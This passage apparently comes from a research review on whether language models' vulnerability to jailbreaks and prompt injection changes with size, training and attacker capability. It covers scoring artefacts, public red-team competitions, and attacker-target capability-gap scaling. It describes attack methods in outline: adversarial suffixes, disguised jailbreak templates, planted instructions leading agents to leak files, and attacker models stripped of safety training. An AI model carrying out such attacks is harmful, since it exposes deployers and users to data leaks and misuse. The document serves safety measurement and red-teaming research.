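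The same thing could easily happen in a comparison of attacks. Suppose 30% of training runs at one size produce a model with a certain weakness, and 60% do at the next size. If a researcher tests one model of each size, there is a 42% chance that only the larger one has the weakness and a 12% chance that only the smaller one does, and either result would look like a threshold.

Other evidence is divided. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned facts from synthetic biographies mixed into web text. The study found sharp transitions that remained when the researchers measured loss. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures, including word length. But Sun and Wang (2025), whom Berti and colleagues also discuss, analysed thousands of public models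 on twelve standard tests and found no sharp transition on any test. Averaging over so many models could hide jumps that occur at different sizes in different model families.

None of these experiments involved an attack. Apart from the 32-billion-parameter model of Du and colleagues, the clearest evidence for real transitions comes from models with at most a few billion parameters. That evidence is about whether a model can do something at all, and refusal may behave differently. In the exact-match argument, a long answer requires many separate successes, whereas a refusal may depend on only one or two choices at the start of the reply.

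### How judges can create a jump

Attack studies usually score each reply as either a success or a failure. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), for example, counts an attempt as a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges rule the reply harmful. Suppose the judges decide independently, and each would call 30% of the first model's replies harmful, then 50%, 70% and 90% for the next three models. Then 3%, 19%, 53% and 92% of attempts would count as jailbreaks. Each judge's rate rises in equal steps, but the jailbreak rate starts near zero and then climbs steeply. Real judges tend to agree more often than independent ones would, which would weaken the effect.

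Judges also make mistakes, and they may make different mistakes on different models. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the formula

measured success rate = (share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate))

In their example, attacks on two models truly succeed 50% of the time, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more harmful replies from the first model and wrongly flags more harmless ones from the second. They note that this happens in practice, as when researchers testing Claude 2.1 found that their judges often mistook one of its safe behaviours for a harmful reply, which rarely happened with other models. A judge could therefore record a jump in vulnerability when a new model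 differs from its predecessor only in writing style.

### Counting a model as broken after one success

Many studies attack a model several times and count a prompt as broken if any attempt works. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

This formula is closely related to exact match, because a model has to refuse every attempt to stay unbroken, just as an exact match requires every token to be right. The table shows the result for 100 attempts.

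| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 63% |
| 5% | 99% |

If these are four models of increasing size, a tester who reports the right-hand column will describe a change from almost safe to almost certainly broken, even though the rate in the left-hand column never exceeds 5%. The size at which the jump seems to happen also depends on the number of attempts. With 100 attempts, a model has an even chance of breaking when its rate per attempt is about 0.7%, but with 10,000 attempts, a rate of about 0.007% is enough. The same models would therefore seem to cross a threshold at a smaller size if the tester made more attempts. Real curves usually rise more slowly than this formula implies, because some prompts are much more likely to succeed than others.

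Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two ways of counting. The reported success rates against a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters were 89% for one jailbreak method and 31% for a rival. But the researchers who made the comparison had sampled 392 replies per prompt with the first method and selected the best, and had sampled only one with the rival. Over 392 attempts, even a 1% success rate per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

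To test the effect of repetition alone, Chouldechova and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times, without any jailbreak. With a setting that made the replies more random, 83% of the questions got at least one reply that the judge counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 31% for a single reply. Some of the questions were not harmful, so neither number is a good estimate of how unsafe the model is.

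### Weaknesses too rare for the test

A test that finds no successful attacks only sets an upper limit on the true success rate. For n independent trials, that limit is about 3/n with 95% confidence, or 0.75% for 400 trials. If the true rate were 0.75% per attempt, an attacker would still have about a 53% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this rule to eight widely used sets of test prompts, including HarmBench (400 prompts) and AdvBench (520 prompts). A model whose true rate of harmful replies is 0.1% has a 59% chance of giving none on AdvBench. At a true rate of 1%, that chance falls to 0.5%. If two models of neighbouring sizes had these rates, one would probably give no harmful replies and the other at least one, and a reader might conclude that the weakness had just appeared.

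The real uncertainty is often greater, because many prompts in these sets are variations on a few templates. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the extra versions add little information. Kaur shows that if prompts come in groups of ten with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, the set is only as informative as about half as many independent prompts. The limit for 400 prompts would then be roughly 1.4% instead of 0.75%.

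Comparing two models takes even more data than setting an upper limit on one model's rate of harmful replies. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that gives harmful replies 1% of the time and one that gives them 0.5% of the time, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. The largest of the eight sets has 2,100. Kaur still considers such tests useful for harms that occur at least 1% of the time. A clean result on several hundred prompts is good evidence that a model doesn't have such a problem, and it can be stronger evidence than a single observed failure is that the model does.

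### Why a breach can still be sudden

Sudden vulnerabilities can do real harm even when the jump comes from how success is measured, because a security breach is often all-or-nothing. If the book-club assistant reveals the ending of the novel, the reader knows the ending, no matter how many times the assistant had come close to revealing it before. If an email assistant obeys a planted instruction to forward a confidential file, the file has left the company. For failures like these, the all-or-nothing score measures what the owner cares about, and a smoother score would not reduce the number of breaches.

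Suppose an updated model raises the success rate per attempt from 0.1% to 1%, and attackers make 100 attempts a day. The chance of a breach on any day rises from 10% to 63%. The owner's risk has changed abruptly, even though the success rate per attempt is still low and may have been growing smoothly for years.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that the best metric depends on what people value, and that they know of no research on whether human judgement itself has thresholds. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes the related point that the dispute is also about what a score means for real mastery of a task. For example, an answer with three of its four digits right is of little use to an engineer who needs a correct sum.

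Other harms come in degrees. A half-correct answer to a dangerous question may give an attacker part of what they need, and a slightly biased summary may mislead only some readers. For harms like these, a yes-or-no score can miss damage below the cut-off and exaggerate the change when a model crosses it.

The metric critique does improve the chance of foreseeing a breach. The owner in the example could have calculated the 63% in advance from the success rate per attempt, if somebody had measured that rate while it was still small. Measuring a small rate takes a lot of testing, since at 0.1% a tester needs about 10,000 attempts to see ten successes.

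### Continuous measures of vulnerability

Researchers can measure vulnerability continuously in three main ways, and each leaves something out.

| Measure | What it registers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the harmful reply | Rising risk before any test produces a harmful reply | Harmful replies in other words, and changes in the probability of refusal |
| Log-odds of the success rate | Changes among very low or very high rates | Anything the judge misses, and rates of exactly 0% or 100% |
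| Effort to first success | How much an attacker has to spend | The true cost when no attack succeeds, and better attacks that nobody tried |

The probability of a harmful reply is the closest equivalent to the probability of a correct token. A tester with access to the model's internal probabilities can calculate how likely a specific reply is without waiting for the model to produce it. But any specific long reply is extremely unlikely. Even if a model gives every token a 90% chance, a 200-token reply has a probability of less than one in a billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore uses the probability of keywords that signal a harmful reply to predict how often a model will show behaviour that never appeared in testing. This approach can miss harmful replies that don't contain the keywords.

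Du and colleagues' objection about exam questions applies here too. A larger model may give a higher probability to every sensible reply, harmful or not. Suppose a small model gives a harmful reply a probability of 0.1% and a refusal 40%, with the rest going to irrelevant text, while a larger model gives them 0.2% and 90%. The harmful reply has become twice as likely, but slightly less likely relative to refusal. A tester who tracked only the harmful reply would miss the larger rise in the probability of refusal.

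Log-odds make small rates easier to compare. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), one way of disguising harmful requests raised the log-odds of success by 1.7 to 2.9 in all twelve models tested. But log-odds are calculated from a judge's yes-or-no verdicts, so they cannot recover differences that those verdicts leave out. They also magnify the judge's mistakes when success is rare. In the same comparison, if the judge wrongly flagged more than about 1.8% of harmless replies, the lowest success rates could be entirely false alarms.

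Effort to first success can be measured in attempts, compute or money. This measure suits security because attackers have budgets, and Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with the attacker's compute. A single measurement is unreliable, though. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, the first success comes within 69 attempts half the time, but about one attacker in twenty succeeds within 5 and about one in twenty needs more than 298.

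*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, estimated how much an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks. For the latter two, the test gives only a minimum cost, so it cannot show how much their robustness differs. The cost also depends on the attacker, since someone with more skill, or with a better model to write the prompts, could jailbreak the same system for less.

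## The view that training and the attacker's relative ability matter more than size

Better measurement can show whether a jump is real, but it doesn't explain why models of similar size can differ so much in vulnerability. On the third view, training and the attacker's relative ability explain vulnerability better than size does, so asking whether it emerges with scale focuses on the wrong variable. If the book-club assistant was trained on thousands of tricks for extracting the ending, it may resist readers who would easily fool a larger assistant. But it may still reveal the ending to someone much more persuasive.

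### Two public competitions

The security company Gray Swan ran two large competitions in which members of the public attacked AI agents, language models that can use tools such as email or a web browser. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe the earlier one in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. In March and April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. In one scenario, they tried to make a medical clerk's assistant reveal another patient's records. Over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded, and attackers made every model break every kind of rule tested.

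Zou and colleagues found little correlation between a model's robustness and its size, its capability or the amount of computation it used for reasoning. They describe GPT-4.5 as about ten times as large as GPT-4o, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks succeeded much more often against one than against the other.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which sponsored the competition, compared the models' robustness with their scores on the science test GPQA. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives an R² of 0.097, meaning that capability, as measured by GPQA, accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

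*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later competition, which covered only prompt injection through emails, code or web pages. An attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and hide this from the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

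More capable models were slightly less vulnerable. The correlation between the attack success rate and the score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, was r = −0.31 (p = 0.3). If capability and vulnerability were unrelated, a sample of this size would show a correlation at least this strong about 30% of the time. The r² is 0.096, almost the same as AISI's figure for the earlier competition.

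Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training recipe seem to matter more than its capability. In their main example, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which contributed to the analysis, writes in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that the models differed sharply and that the differences did not follow capability uniformly.

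### What 13 models can and cannot show

Capability could still matter even though the correlation among the 13 models was not significant. The 95% confidence interval for r runs from about −0.74 to +0.29, so the results are consistent with either a strong protective effect or a weak harmful one. With so few models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.55 in either direction to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were −0.5, a competition like this would produce a non-significant result more than half the time.

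The uncertainty is even larger because the 13 models included three from the Claude family and two each from the GPT-5 and Nova families, and related models tend to share weaknesses. All 13 were also fairly capable, so if vulnerability changes most between weak and strong models, this sample won't show most of the change. The competition also provides little evidence about the effect of parameter counts, since several of the developers don't publish them.

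Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) used a larger sample in *Breaking Agent Backbones*. They collected 194,331 attacks from players of an online game and tested 34 models on attacks from that collection. They found no correlation between size and security, but models that reasoned before answering were more secure. Zou and colleagues had found only a marginal benefit from reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and almost none in o3-mini.

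The competitions show that capability alone does not predict vulnerability. Gemini 2.5 Pro faced about 19,600 attempts, so chance alone cannot explain the gap between it and Kimi K2. The number of attackers doesn't seem to explain it either, because most models faced a similar number, and attacks did not succeed more often against models that more people attacked.

The case for training is weaker, because nobody measured its effect. Dziemian and colleagues infer its importance from differences in robustness that capability doesn't explain, but developers also differ in other ways, such as their pretraining text. The explanation also fits poorly with the result for Meta's SecAlign-70B, which was trained to resist prompt injection but was in the group of open models that were generally less robust. Training a model to be secure therefore doesn't guarantee that it will withstand people who keep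 inventing new attacks.

### Changing the defences while the model stays the same

Comparisons within a single model give better evidence, because its size cannot explain the differences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI described a model that took his team about five hours to jailbreak for help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. He attributed the difference to the developer's work to prevent biological misuse. Some of that work may have gone into separate filters around the model, so the comparison shows the value of defences in general, not just training.

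AISI also compared two systems released six months apart. Its experts needed ten minutes to jailbreak one and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to jailbreak the other. Davies contrasts this with the mild effect of capability in the competition data. The costs in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* vary even more, from $58 for Grok 4.5 to probably more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI notes that every weakness it found belonged to a known type with an existing defence.

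OpenAI has tried to build such resistance into a model. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker whose prompt injections OpenAI added to the training of GPT-5.6. The model became steadily more robust as training continued. OpenAI also used this attacker to test the finished model, which probably makes the improvement look larger than it would against an unfamiliar one.

The software around a model also matters. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, ran a contest in which every team used the same 20-billion-parameter model but wrote its own software for prompting it and handling its replies. Attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending teams, and by 23.3 points between the best and worst attacking teams.

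In another experiment, Jain and colleagues found that the model that better resisted one attack was worse at resisting another. Attackers extracted a secret password from Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 of 60 contests and from Gemini 2.5 Pro in 3. When they instead tried to make the model accept a forged change to a reviewer's score, they succeeded 26 times out of 60 against Gemini and never against Opus. No single ranking by size or capability could predict both results.

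*Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) reports a method that jailbroke all 40 models tested. The number of rounds it needed depended more on how developers had aligned a model than on the model's size. The median was under ten rounds for 31 of the 40 models.

### The gap between attacker and target

In most of these studies, the attackers were people whose ability nobody had measured. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as attackers instead, so they could measure the ability of attackers and targets on the same scale. They removed the safety training from 22 open models so that the models would not refuse to attack, then set them against 29 targets, including closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs.

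The attackers tried to get answers to 50 harmful requests, using up to four published methods. A request counted as a success if any of up to about 25 attempts worked, and the researchers kept the best method's result for each pair. They measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering 14 subjects.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its exam score, with a rank correlation above 0.84. The researchers also took the highest success rate that any attacker achieved against each target. This rate fell gradually as the targets' exam scores approached the best attacker's score of about 62%, then rapidly once a target was more capable than that attacker. A sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, fitted this pattern with an R² of 0.83.

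That figure leaves out the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, which were much harder to jailbreak than expected from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training is the reason. Llama 2 is known for refusing even some harmless requests, and Meta seems to have trained Llama 3 8B on attacks. Leaving these models out makes sense if the aim is to describe typical recent models, since later Llama models follow the general pattern. But it removes the clearest cases in which training mattered more than capability.

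The researchers then fitted a separate line for each target. They defined the capability gap as the difference between the two exam scores in log-odds:

gap = log-odds of attacker's score − log-odds of target's score

log-odds of attack success = k × gap + b

The slope, k, shows how quickly success rises as the attacker becomes more capable. The other constant, b, is the log-odds of success when attacker and target have the same score. The line differs between targets, so the gap alone does not determine success. The value of b ranges from −4.15 to +2.98, which means an equally capable attacker would succeed on about 1.6% of requests to the most robust target and 95% of requests to the least robust.

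The table uses these lines to compare targets of nearly the same size.

| Target | Exam score | Success of an equally capable attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22% | 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 39% |

Llama 2 7B and Vicuna 7B are especially useful to compare because they started from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training. Neither size nor capability can explain why one is so much easier to jailbreak. The line fits Llama 2 7B poorly, so 1.6% is only a rough estimate, but the difference between the models is too large for that to matter much.

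The individual lines are weaker evidence that more capable targets are harder to attack. Each line covers one target, so the gap changes only when the attacker changes, and the line shows only that better attackers succeed more often. The claim about targets depends on comparing models from different developers, with different safety training, after removing the four exceptions.

### Why the curve looks abrupt

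A sigmoid is steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a small change in relative ability can turn an attack that usually works into one that usually fails. This table uses the typical line that Panfilov and colleagues chose for their forecasts, with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker that scores 73% on the exam has a gap of about +1 over a target that scores 50%.

| Capability gap | Log-odds of success | Success rate |
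|---|---|---|
| +2 | +2.67 | 94% |
| +1 | +0.94 | 72% |
| 0 | −0.79 | 31% |
| −1 | −2.52 | 7% |
| −2 | −4.25 | 1.4% |

The success rate drops by 41 percentage points between +1 and 0, but by only about 6 between −1 and −2. In log-odds, however, every step is the same size, so someone could have predicted the 7% at −1 from just the 72% at +1 and the 31% at 0.

Real results scatter around such lines, and for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the R² was only about 0.3. Both targets were more capable than every attacker, so the data covered only the bottom of the curve, where differences in success are small and hard to measure. However, Panfilov and colleagues combined the lines for the Qwen2.5 targets into one curve, which predicted the results for the closed reasoning models well even though it was not fitted to them. The curve for Llama 3 was different because those models were better protected, so a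 forecaster has to guess which family a future model will resemble.

The steep part of the curve also means that a model can become vulnerable without changing. Suppose a deployed model scores 50% on the exam, and the best attacker that anyone can freely download scores 40%. The typical line gives a success rate of 18%. If someone releases an open model that scores 62%, and attackers remove its safety training, the rate rises to 51%. A graph of vulnerability against the size of the deployed model could not show this jump. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend that developers retest existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

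Panfilov and colleagues found that an attacker's success was most closely related to its scores in social sciences such as psychology, and suggest that persuasion may be the reason. The newer *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) compared models that attacked Google's Gemini 4 Argon. It also found that capable models make better attackers, but suggests that success is related to ability in other areas of cybersecurity. The best attacker was better at making its instructions look like a normal part of the user's task. Capable models do well on most tests, so it is hard to tell which skill matters.

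Training can also make a model a better attacker than its exam score suggests, but it may not work when the target is much more capable than the attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) explains why two earlier methods failed against leading models. They rewarded the attacker for each success, but it never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Developers who tested a new model only with such an attacker could mistake the attacker's failure for real security.

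### The forecast for human attackers

Panfilov and colleagues used their typical line to predict how well people will jailbreak future models, treating a human attacker as a model that scores 89.8% on the exam. The line gives a success rate of about 49% against a target that scores 85%, 31% against one that matches the human score, and 11% against one that scores 95%. They concluded that human attackers will become less effective as models overtake them.

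This forecast depends heavily on the assumed human score. Against a target that scores 90%, it gives a success rate of 30%. The rate would be 17% if the human score were 85% instead, and 62% if it were 95%. Few individuals could score 90% in 14 subjects from law to engineering, but someone with a much lower score might still be excellent at misleading a chatbot. The researchers didn't measure how well any person did on either task.

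The prediction also treats human ability as fixed, but people learn from earlier attempts, share methods and can use AI models. The researchers partly acknowledge this when they call humans "lifelong learners". An expert working with a strong model may therefore succeed against targets that would defeat the same expert working alone.

A 2026 competition offers some evidence on the forecast, though only indirectly, since it measured prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Dziemian and colleagues note that leading models now score above 90% on exams like the one the study used, so by the study's measure they have caught up with the assumed human attacker. People still broke all 13 models in the competition. If attempts were independent, the success rates per attempt would give a person with 25 tries about a 12% chance of breaking Claude Opus 4.5 at least once and an 89% chance of breaking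 Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a wide range suggests that predicting all future models from a single line would often be badly wrong.

AISI's experts needed far longer to jailbreak the newer of their two systems, as the forecast predicts. However, AISI attributes most such differences to developers' effort on defences, not to models becoming more capable. The forecast could therefore turn out to be right because of that effort rather than greater capability, and it would then fail for any capable model whose developer put little effort into safety.

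### Size within one family

People who think size matters can reply that comparisons between developers hide its effect. Suppose attacks succeed 8% of the time on one developer's small model and 4% on its large one, while the rates for a second, more careful developer are 2% and 1%. In both families, attacks succeed half as often on the large model. But someone who compared the first developer's large model with the second developer's small one would conclude that larger models are more vulnerable.

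The 2026 competition gives some support to this reply. Within the Claude family, attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, so vulnerability fell as capability rose. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was also more capable and more robust than Nova 1 Premier. However, three models would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six, and of the three Claude models, only Haiku could think before acting. Anthropic may also have given its models different amounts of safety training.

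The open models that Panfilov and colleagues targeted have known sizes, so we can look more closely at the effect of size. The next table uses the study's fitted lines to estimate how often two attackers would succeed against models from the same family. One attacker scores 21% on the exam and the other 62%, roughly the weakest and strongest in the study.

| Target | Success of weak attacker | Success of strong attacker |
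|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 84% | 97% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 27% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 69% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22% | 85% |

In the Qwen2.5 family, the largest model is much safer than the smallest against the weak attacker, but the two are almost equally vulnerable to the strong one. A tester who used only weak attackers would greatly overestimate how much size protects a model. In the Llama 3.1 family, the larger model is more vulnerable to both attackers. Even within a family, then, larger models are only sometimes safer, and how much safer depends on the attacker's strength.

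Larger models may also gain more from the same safety training. They did with the staged method in the Qwen3 experiment, and Howe and colleagues found that larger models need fewer examples when developers train them on attacks. If this holds generally, a larger model would be safer only if its developer trained it well, so size and training are compatible explanations. The standard method in the Qwen3 experiment is consistent with this, since it left the larger models less safe.

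Other families do not follow the order seen in Claude 4.5. In *INFUSE* (2026), a set of prompt-injection tests, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 8.4% on the much smaller GPT-5 Nano. The smaller model may have been safer partly because it was less able to carry out the planted instructions. Newer versions are not always safer either. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, the types of attack used on all three models succeeded on 2.72% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the difference came from simple persuasion in a single message, which worked 0.42% of the time on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1.

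## Whether jailbreaks become easier or harder as models grow

Models from different developers differ in training as well as size, so the best evidence on size comes from series of models that one developer trained in much the same way. The three views imply different results for such a series. If a vulnerability depends on a capability threshold, attacks should fail against the small models and start working at some size. If the jumps come from the way attacks are scored, they should shrink or disappear on a log-odds scale. If training matters more than size, the trend should be weak in models without safety training and should change when developers add it.

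### Models without safety training

Howe and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests, on ten Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so ranking them by parameters or by training compute gives the same order.

The researchers turned each model into a classifier by replacing its output layer and training it on 20,000 examples of one of six tasks. Four of the tasks were to recognise spam, tell whether a film review was positive, pick the more helpful of two conversations, and pick the more harmless of two conversations. The other two were simple puzzles, such as deciding which of two words is longer. In a seventh task, chat versions of Qwen2.5 had to refuse harmful questions.

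All three attacks added a short string of meaningless text to the input. One tried strings at random, while the other two searched for strings that pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Fooling a spam filter is not strictly a jailbreak, because the filter doesn't refuse anything. But classification has a clear right answer, and even the smallest model can do it well enough to be tested.

Counting only examples that the model classified correctly before the attack is especially important when comparing models of different sizes. Without an attack, the smallest Pythia model classified about 86% of film reviews correctly, and the largest about 96%. Without this rule, an attack that did nothing would seem to succeed about 14% of the time against the smallest model and 4% against the largest, so larger models would appear more robust.

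The effect of size depended on the task. Larger Pythia models were much more robust on film reviews but not reliably more robust on spam, and size made no difference on the word-length puzzle. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness, but not on spam. These results are poor evidence for a capability threshold, since the model easiest to attack on film reviews was also the least capable.

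Part of the unevenness is due to chance. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024), an early report on the project, compared Pythia models that differed only in their random seed or in which late pretraining checkpoint they came from. These differences sometimes affected robustness more than doubling the model's size did, and occasionally more than increasing it tenfold.

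### What safety training changes

The trend was much clearer in the chat models, which had been through safety training. Each Qwen2.5 chat model resisted the attack better than the next smaller one. Howe and colleagues think this is because larger models learn more from the same safety training.

They tested that explanation with adversarial training, which means attacking a model and training it on the attacked examples with the correct answers. In each round, they added 200 new attacked examples to a pool and trained the model on 1,000 examples, some attacked and some ordinary. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attacks' success rate from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds, it fell below 5% for models of every size.

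Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given level of robustness, but each round took more compute, and so did the training overall. Size therefore helps when attacked examples are scarce, for instance because people have to write them, but hurts when compute is scarce. Larger models that started out more robust kept their lead during training but did not extend it.

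In the early report, Howe and colleagues also described an apparent threshold, "a phase transition for robustness transfer at 100M parameters". After training on random strings, only larger models became more robust to the stronger search attack. In the version they published in 2025, they found nearly the reverse. Training cut the search attack's success rate against small models from over 95% to under 75% but helped larger models less.

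The change in training schedule may explain this. In the early experiments, all sizes had the same number of rounds. In the later ones, the researchers tried to give every size a similar amount of compute, so the smallest model had up to 250 rounds and the largest had 5. If so, the threshold appeared because the early experiments held rounds constant instead of compute.

Larger models did generalize better in another test. The researchers trained models against adversarial strings at the end of the input, then moved the strings to 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When the strings came at the beginning, training did not reliably help models of any size.

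### The attacker's compute and the defender's

Attack success rose much more smoothly with the attacker's compute than it fell with model size. Howe and colleagues describe the relationship with a straight line:

log-odds of success = a × log(attack compute) + b

The slope, a, shows how much an attacker gains from extra compute. If a were 0.5, a hundred times as much compute would multiply the odds of success by ten. The slope was usually lower for larger models, but it was higher for them in one search attack on spam.

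Larger Pythia models also took more search steps to attack, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number. Each step takes more compute on a larger model because the attack has to run the model. The researchers therefore usually measured attack compute as a share of the compute used to pretrain the target. On the spam task, an attack that used 0.0001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of the pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time.

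They then compared the two sides' spending. For each model size, they estimated how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time as the defender spends more on adversarial training. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the results lie roughly on a line, which corresponds to

attack compute needed = c × (adversarial training compute)^s

The slope, s, was below 1 at every size. If it were 0.5, a defender who spent 100 times as much would force the attacker to spend only 10 times as much. Attacks would therefore succeed more often if both sides spent 100 times as much. The slope was even lower against attacks the model had not trained on.

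Size affects this balance mainly through c. When defenders used the same amount of compute, larger models took more compute to attack. If that trend continued, a large enough model would take more compute to attack than to defend, even with s below 1. Howe and colleagues present this as an extrapolation. It is based on small classifiers and one defence, and a real attacker could switch to a method the defender had not prepared for.

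### The same requests sent to twelve models

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* includes only one test of chat models, and its largest model has 14 billion parameters. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* extends the comparison to much larger models. The study tested twelve models on 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. The table gives the success rates per prompt for the two model families tested at three sizes each.

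| Model | Plain request | Disguised request | Rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 11.8% | 70.8% | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8% | 51.2% | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 12.6% | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.0% | 65.6% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 10.6% | 53.8% | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.4% | 17.4% | 1.8 |

The disguise seems to affect small models far more when measured in percentage points, raising the success rate by 59 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 11 for the largest. The effect is much more even in log-odds, ranging from 1.7 to 2.9 across the twelve models, so the disguise multiplied the odds of success by about 6 to 18. This fits the measurement view, since an effect that is fairly constant in log-odds can look very uneven in percentage points. Plain requests understated the risk but ranked the models almost exactly as disguised ones did.

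The results for disguised requests can also show whether vulnerability falls at a steady rate as models grow. The next table shows each change between two models as a rate per tenfold increase in parameters.

| Step | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 7B | −17 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | −38 | −2.0 |
| Llama, 1B to 3B | −25 | −1.0 |
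| Llama, 3B to 70B | −27 | −1.2 |

In log-odds, vulnerability falls almost three times as fast between the two larger Qwen2.5 models as between the two smaller ones. Extending the line through the two smaller models would have predicted a success rate of about 33% for the largest, but the actual rate was 12.6%. Proponents of the measurement view therefore can't attribute the faster drop simply to the use of percentages.

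But three models are too few to establish that the trend bends. If the success rate at 7 billion parameters had been 35% instead of 51%, all three points would lie on a straight line. With 400 prompts per model, luck in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain a difference of 16 percentage points, but an unusual training run could. The Llama results barely bend, although that comparison mixes two generations of models.

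The researcher also ran models under 8 billion parameters locally in a compressed form, but ran the 70- and 72-billion-parameter models on a hosting service that used its own settings and may have filtered requests. For Qwen2.5, the fall gets steeper exactly where this switch happens. The study didn't run any model both ways, which would have shown how much of the fall comes from the switch.

Two other models in the study show that parameter count can be an unreliable guide to vulnerability. Phi-3.5-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 25.4% of the disguised requests, less than half the rate of the similar-sized Llama model. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, did so for 41.0%. Mixtral uses only about 13 billion parameters for each token, which makes its high rate less surprising, and it was also the oldest model tested.

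### How a judge's mistakes can bend a curve

A judge that has the same error rates on every model can still change the shape of a trend. Suppose the true attack success rates on three models of increasing size are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If the judge flags every harmful reply but also wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, the measured rates are 11.8%, 3.0% and 2.1%. The true log-odds fall in nearly equal steps, from −2.2 to −4.6 to −6.9. The measured log-odds fall from −2.0 to −3.5 to −3.8, so robustness seems to improve little after the second model.

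Automated judges may also make more mistakes on small models, because these more often give confused replies that are neither a clear refusal nor a clear answer. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, a person rechecked about a tenth of the judge's verdicts. Their agreement was 0.91 for the largest Qwen2.5 model and 0.71 for the smallest, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Across the twelve models, agreement fell almost steadily as attack success rose.

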